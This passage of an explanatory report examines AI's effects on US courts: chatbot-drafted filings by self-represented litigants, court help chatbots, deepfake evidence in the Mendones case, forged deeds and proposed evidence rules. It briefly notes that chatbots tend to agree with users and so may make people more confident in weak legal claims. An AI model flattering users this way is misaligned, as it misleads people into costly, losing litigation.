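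### More paper and more dismissals

Lawyers at Fisher Phillips describe self-represented opponents who write far more than such litigants used to. One filed a memorandum of more than 40 pages with hundreds of pages of evidence. Another answered a defense lawyer's filing with a seven-page motion within 30 minutes. The firm advises employers to budget 10% to 15% more for such cases.

Shah and Levy's data suggest that these stories are part of a wider change. They counted docket entries, the items in a case's official record, such as motions, orders and hearings. By spring 2025 the average self-represented case had 23.3 entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. Because there were also more cases, the total number of entries per court was 158% higher. Yet the cases took no longer to finish, so federal judges seem to have kept up so far.

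The firm's lawyers also think AI makes these plaintiffs' arguments stronger and harder to dismiss. Cohen-Sasson found the opposite in civil rights cases and a mixed group of cases under other federal laws. He flagged complaints that combined unusually even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and words that chatbots favor. Among complaints that didn't use a court's standard form, the flagged ones typically cited more law, about six references per 1,000 words against 4.4 in the others. But judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases that had ended, compared with 53.6% of the rest.

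A chatbot can easily add citations, but a complaint needs specific facts to survive, and only the plaintiff knows them. Easier drafting may also attract weaker claims, and because chatbots tend to agree with their users, a person with a poor case may become more confident in it. Cohen-Sasson's data can't distinguish between these explanations. Many recent cases are also still open, and the gap may change as they end.

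Shah and Levy, by contrast, found little change in how self-represented cases end. Among those resolved within 180 days, the share dismissed rose only from about 60% to 63%. The two results are compatible because roughly one in six of the completed cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison was flagged, so the extra dismissals among them would raise the overall rate by only about 1.3 percentage points.

An early dismissal takes a judge less time than a trial, but the judge still has to work out what the plaintiff is claiming, check the law and write an order. Federal judges must also read self-represented people's complaints generously, which is harder when the facts are buried under citations.

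### Will legal help get cheaper?

Curl and colleagues challenge the first step in Klapper's argument. They accept that AI will make legal documents cheaper to produce, but point out that clients want results, such as a good settlement. They see three reasons why results may cost as much as before.

One obstacle is the law against practicing law without a license. New York has a form for people whom debt collectors sue, but to fill it out they must decide whether to invoke "laches" (a defense that the other side waited too long). The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form and asked a federal court to protect them from prosecution. It won, but an appeals court overturned the ruling. A company whose chatbot gives the same advice runs a similar risk. But the growth in filings suggests that many people already get this kind of help from ordinary chatbots.

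AI may also add to the courts' load because if opposing lawyers can both write twice as much, each may have to do so to keep up. Curl and colleagues compare this with discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Computers made documents easier to search, but lawyers also used the large volume of digital files to impose work on each other. One association of defense lawyers estimated that the parties hand over more than 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial.

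There are early signs of such an arms race. Docket entries also rose 23% in cases where both sides had lawyers. Zhang and colleagues report that revenue at the largest American law firms grew 13% in 2025 while their billable hours hardly changed, so their clients were paying more per hour. AI seems to have made it cheaper to go without a lawyer, but it doesn't seem to have lowered the fees of expensive lawyers.

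Finally, people still have to make the decisions. If judges receive more cases and longer briefs, they must either take longer or delegate more. Curl and colleagues agree with Klapper that more litigation is coming, but they want judges to adopt AI deliberately, not because they are struggling to keep up. They also discuss appointing more judges, using neutral experts and letting parties choose arbitration by AI.

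More judges would help, but probably not enough on their own. Arbel calculated that moving all $2.7 billion of civil legal aid funding to the federal courts would increase their capacity by at most 30%. Judges' use of AI has limits too, because they have to check its output. If cases doubled, judges would have to halve the time they spend on each, and it is hard to see how they could still read the briefs.

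### The Florida chatbot

Courts can also use AI to help the public directly. Yew praised a Florida chatbot that guides self-represented litigants through court filings in several languages. Saxena didn't name it, but it is probably SANDI, which belongs only to the state trial court in Miami-Dade County. According to *SANDI* (Sigler, 2023), an article by the court's head of public relations, the court launched the chatbot in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT. The court developed it with the National Center for State Courts and the company Advanced Robot Solutions.

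In 2023 SANDI accepted typed and spoken English and Spanish, and the court planned to add Creole. It finds forms and court information, explains legal terms and passes some questions to staff. Live chats handled by the family court's self-help staff fell from about 950 a month to about 55. At ten minutes a chat, that would save about 150 hours a month, nearly one full-time job. Judges benefit only indirectly, when more people arrive with the right form.

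The court doesn't seem to have published an accuracy rate for SANDI. The drop in live chats shows that fewer people asked for a human, but some of those who didn't ask may have received a wrong answer or given up. Self-help staff could check by grading a few hundred randomly chosen conversations. SANDI began with a prepared set of questions and answers, which should limit how much it makes up, but it isn't clear how much the software has changed since 2023.

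The State Justice Institute, which helped pay for SANDI, says courts in Arizona and Los Angeles also have chatbots. Philadelphia's Municipal Court has one for landlord-tenant disputes and another for consumer debt, according to *NCSC partners with Philadelphia municipal court on digital assistants*.

These services mostly explain procedure, so someone who wants help with an argument is likely to turn to ChatGPT. In its order *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants*, the Miami court (the Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida) notes that self-represented people increasingly prepare court papers with AI, and warns of invented facts and law.

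### Would more cases be a failure?

More lawsuits could mean that people are enforcing rights they couldn't afford to enforce before, or that they are wasting their own time and the court's. Judging by the federal figures, both seem to be happening. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, and dismissals by judges rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500. Dismissals therefore grew by roughly five for every two additional settlements. A settlement usually gives the plaintiff something, though some defendants pay to be rid of a weak case.

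Self-represented plaintiffs still rarely win outright. In employment cases that courts decided on the merits from 2023 to 2025, they lost more than 40 times as often as they won, according to LexisNexis (2026). Levy said in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that more people are reaching court, but that it is "sort of unclear" whether they are getting more justice.

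The poorest litigants seem to have gained less than others. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. But so many more people sued that the number with waivers must still have risen, by roughly 30%.

All these figures come from federal courts, which hear less than 5% of the country's cases. There seems to be no national count of self-represented filings in state courts since chatbots spread. Shah and Levy expect a larger effect there because state courts are cheaper and simpler to use. That is plausible, but most people without lawyers in state courts are defendants, and AI would affect them differently from plaintiffs.

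More than 70% of defendants in debt collection suits lose because they never respond, according to Curl and colleagues. Suppose a court receives 10,000 of these suits a year and spends two minutes on each of the 7,000 that go unanswered. If chatbots helped 1,400 of those defendants respond, and each then had a 20-minute hearing, the court would be better for hearing them but would need another 420 hours a year, even with no new filings.

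Debt collectors can use AI as well, to file suits in bulk. Another 7,000 unanswered suits would take the court only about 233 hours, but 7,000 more people would lose without a hearing.

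## How can courts deal with AI-generated evidence?

Judges can no longer rely on how a recording looks or sounds, so Yew was largely right about human review. But courts can still expose many fakes by asking who made a recording, when and on what device. In early December 2026, neither the federal courts nor California's seem to have had a rule written for deepfakes, so judges were deciding these disputes under the ordinary rules of evidence.

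### Fakes, and genuine recordings called fake

Yew said that a party may offer an AI-made recording as genuine, or may claim that the other side's genuine recording is a deepfake. The second tactic is known as the "deepfake defense". Liars gain an advantage, called the "liar's dividend", once everyone knows how easy fakes are to make.

*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that was convincing enough to get someone indicted. Nobody has established that the informant used AI. The government later had the case dismissed, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

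In the Wisconsin trial of Kyle Rittenhouse, an unsupported claim about AI kept prosecutors from zooming in on an iPad video that was already in evidence. The defense objected that Apple's pinch-to-zoom feature uses AI to manipulate video. As Mitchell describes, the judge required the prosecutors to prove through an expert that zooming would not alter the footage. They had no expert ready.

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, the party who offers a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is what the party says it is. A witness who was there and recognizes the scene is usually enough. If both sides then have a reasonable case, the jury decides whether the recording is genuine, as Thomson Reuters explains. California's Evidence Code sets a similar test. This low standard lets people use phone videos without hiring an expert, but it also means that one lying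 or mistaken witness can get a fake admitted.

### The Alameda County case

Yew's example was almost certainly *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, a housing dispute. Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who had no lawyer, asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski to rule for them without a trial. Kolakowski suspected that AI had created or altered nine of their exhibits, including two video testimonials from a witness named Geri Haas.

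Another exhibit seemed to show the real Haas, so the judge could compare it with the suspect videos. Berman, a lawyer who writes about electronic evidence, quotes the order. The person in the suspect videos had a different accent and gestures, spoke in a monotone and didn't pause where people normally would. The mouth movements did not match the words, and the picture seemed to loop. In another exhibit, a man in color stood against a black-and-white background from a doorbell camera. Two screenshots that supposedly came from different messaging services had the same menu bar.

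At a hearing on June 12, 2025, Maridol Mendones said some witnesses were dead or that she couldn't contact them. On July 11, Kolakowski ordered the plaintiffs to explain the exhibits in sworn declarations, according to eDiscovery Today. Mendones then admitted that the testimonials involved AI but blamed Haas for supplying them.

Kolakowski did not believe her. According to the file's metadata (the details a device stores with a recording), one of the videos was filmed on an iPhone 6 Plus, and Apple's own AI features need a much newer phone. The phone's age is weak evidence by itself, because Haas could have used another company's AI software. But a video made that way would not normally have metadata showing that an old phone's rear camera recorded it directly. The judge also suspected that someone had added to the metadata later, because it included oddities such as a copyright claim.

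On September 9, 2025, the judge dismissed the case permanently. She thought a fine was too light and criminal prosecution too severe. Excluding only the exhibits she could prove were fake would be "effectively toothless", because she might miss others.

Yew's account mostly matches the order. In Saxena's version of it, "someone" recited an unavailable witness's words, which could suggest a human actor, but the judge found that AI had generated the person on screen. The word "repeatedly" may refer to the two videos, which the plaintiffs submitted with the same motion.

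Kolakowski remained suspicious of four other exhibits, but wrote that the court did "not have the time, funding, or technical expertise" to analyze them. The fakes she caught were crude, and better software would probably not produce a looping picture or a robotic voice. But a better fake could still contradict a real video of the same person, and whoever submitted it would still have to explain under oath where it came from.

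### A forged property title

Yew's other example was a forged property title that a county office certifies as a public record. She called this "bootstrapping". The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* recounts a version with a vehicle title that she had earlier told NBC News.

Suppose a forger uses AI to make a deed in which an elderly woman transfers her house to him, with a fake signature and notary's stamp. He takes it to the county recorder. The staff check that the deed has the required parts, but not whether she signed it, and they add it to the public record. The forger then orders a certified copy, and the county truthfully certifies that the copy matches the deed in its files.

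A certified copy of a recorded deed needs no witness to authenticate it in court. California's Evidence Code also generally presumes that the person named on the deed signed and delivered it, unless someone proves otherwise. A forger who gets a fake deed recorded therefore benefits from that presumption without anyone having checked with the owner.

The best place to check for a forged deed is the recorder's office, before the deed becomes a public record. Staff could write to the owner at the address already on file, or call the notary at an independently listed number. California notaries must keep a journal and take a thumbprint from anyone who signs a deed, so a forger who made up a notary's stamp would have no matching journal entry.

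A judge can make the same inquiries later, but only if someone objects. If the owner is a party, she will say that she never signed. In Yew's version, however, neither the lawyers nor the parties know that AI made the document, perhaps because the parties inherited the house or bought it from the forger. Nobody would have a reason to challenge it. People forged deeds long before AI, and AI mainly makes good forgeries cheaper and easier to produce.

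### Can people or software spot a deepfake?

Henry Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance overall, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). They were no better than chance on images and audio, and below chance on video and text. Legal training didn't help, and people were most confident about the type of material they judged worst.

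They accepted too many fake images and audio clips and rejected too much genuine video and text, so their mistakes are relevant to both of Yew's problems. A judge who trusts a first impression of a disputed video might be less accurate than chance.

But the task was to classify individual items, whereas a judge can question people and compare a recording with other evidence, as Kolakowski did. Yew's phrase "almost going to be worthless" fairly describes looking and listening, but it is too pessimistic about the rest of a judge's work. While still on the bench, she told Thomson Reuters that judges' existing tools for deciding authenticity were useful.

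Software may not solve the problem either. On October 15, 2026, the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules heard from a panel that included Shira Anderson of OpenAI and Devin Norder of Meta, two companies that make AI media tools. According to Brinsa, Anderson did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. She added that each company has its own watermarks (marks that identify AI output), so there is no universal check. Norder said that people can't distinguish media made by recent models from authentic material. Anderson is a policy lawyer and was making a forecast, but her doubt is notable because OpenAI has an interest in promoting its own safeguards.

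Courts can still use an imperfect detector, but they should use it only on recordings that someone has specific grounds to dispute, not to screen everything. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If 10 of every 1,000 recordings are fake, screening them all will flag nine fakes and about 50 genuine recordings, so most of the flags will be wrong. If a court tests only recordings it already has good reason to doubt, and half of those are fake, about 95% of the flags will be right.

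### Would university experts help?

Yew's idea of a bank of university experts makes sense for serious cases. Detection methods go out of date quickly, and researchers have to keep up with them anyway. She pointed out that family and criminal courts already use panels of experts judges can call on. An expert who advises the court is also more useful to a poor litigant than one only the other side can afford.

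The main obstacles are the supply and cost of forensic analysts. Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025) reported that there were too few to verify suspected fakes. California judges can already appoint their own experts, but in civil cases the parties generally pay. If an analysis takes ten hours at $400 an hour, which is only a guess, it costs $4,000, about as much as many civil cases are worth. A university might charge less, but Yew's proposal needs public money to help the people she is worried about.

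Divorce and custody cases may need this most. Michelle O'Neil, a family lawyer in Dallas, said in Fox Business' *Getting divorced?* that courts were seeing a "real increase" in fake evidence, often made with AI. A judge deciding whether to protect a parent from violence also may not be able to wait three weeks for a report, and a judge with 100 cases in a morning can't send many recordings to an expert.

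Judges should start with cheaper checks. They can order a party to produce the original file and, if necessary, the phone it came from, and to state under oath who made the recording and when. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the federal committee, has listed eight kinds of facts that could support a claim of fabrication, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps and gaps in the record of who had the file. By Brinsa's count, a person could see or hear at most two of the eight in the recording itself.

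Most of the other signs are easier to find in the original file, which the party offering it usually has. A self-represented litigant who has received only a compressed copy by text message can't be expected to find them. The judge should order the offering party to produce the original before asking that litigant for proof.

### Where the proposed rules stand

| Proposal | Fakes offered as genuine | Genuine recordings called fake | Status in early December 2026 |
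|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 901(c) | Yes | Partly | Unapproved working draft |
| Federal Rule 707 | No | No | Revised, but not advanced |
| California Senate Bill 11 | Left to the Judicial Council | Left to the Judicial Council | Apparently not law |

Draft Rule 901(c) is the only one that deals directly with Yew's problems. Its text is in the May 2026 *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* by the federal committee's chair, Judge Furman (2026). A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree, so a bare accusation would fail. If the party does this, the side offering the item must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. A witness who vouches for the item will not ordinarily be enough at that point, because witnesses can be fooled too.

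The draft would not stop lawyers from encouraging jurors to distrust all recordings. Furman's committee thinks existing rules can handle that, and cites a New York case in which a federal court overturned a judgment after a defense lawyer claimed, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Canadian judges have received similar advice. According to Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, they should not accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists, but should not dismiss it without consideration either.

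The committee decided in May that the rule wasn't needed yet, partly because so few judges had encountered the problem. In a January 2026 survey of federal judges, only 15 of 931 respondents (1.6%) reported that a litigant had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake. The survey is good evidence that such challenges are rare in federal courts, but it provides little evidence about undetected fakes or about state family courts, which a Virginia judge has called a hotbed for fabricated images.

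Wang and colleagues would make it easier to start an inquiry by requiring only a "specific, articulable basis" for suspecting AI. Suppose a father plays a threatening voicemail, and the mother says it is fake because she was on a flight when she supposedly left it. She has given a specific reason, even if she doesn't yet have her boarding pass. That threshold would suit people without lawyers better, but it would also make it easier to delay a case by attacking genuine evidence.

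Proposed Rule 707 covers acknowledged AI output that a party offers without an expert, such as a facial recognition match presented by someone who only ran the software. The party would have to show that the output meets the same reliability standard as expert testimony. The rule would probably also affect deepfake disputes, because a party who wanted to show a jury a detector's result would ordinarily need an expert to explain it. That would add to the cost for people who can't afford an expert.

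The committee received more than 70 written comments on Rule 707. Some commenters thought it premature, while others, including the ACLU, said that parties were already using machine-generated evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May the committee narrowed the rule from "machine-generated" evidence to AI, added a notice requirement and held it for more study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version would need more than three years to take effect. By November, Law360 was reporting that the rulemaking was stuck over burdens on litigators, the slow pace of the process and the definition of AI.

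California's Senate Bill 11 would have given the Judicial Council until January 1, 2027 to review how AI affects the admissibility of evidence and to write any rules that courts need for assessing claims of AI fabrication, according to CalMatters. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence technology* records that the Assembly passed the bill 79–0 in September 2025, but it does not seem to have become law.
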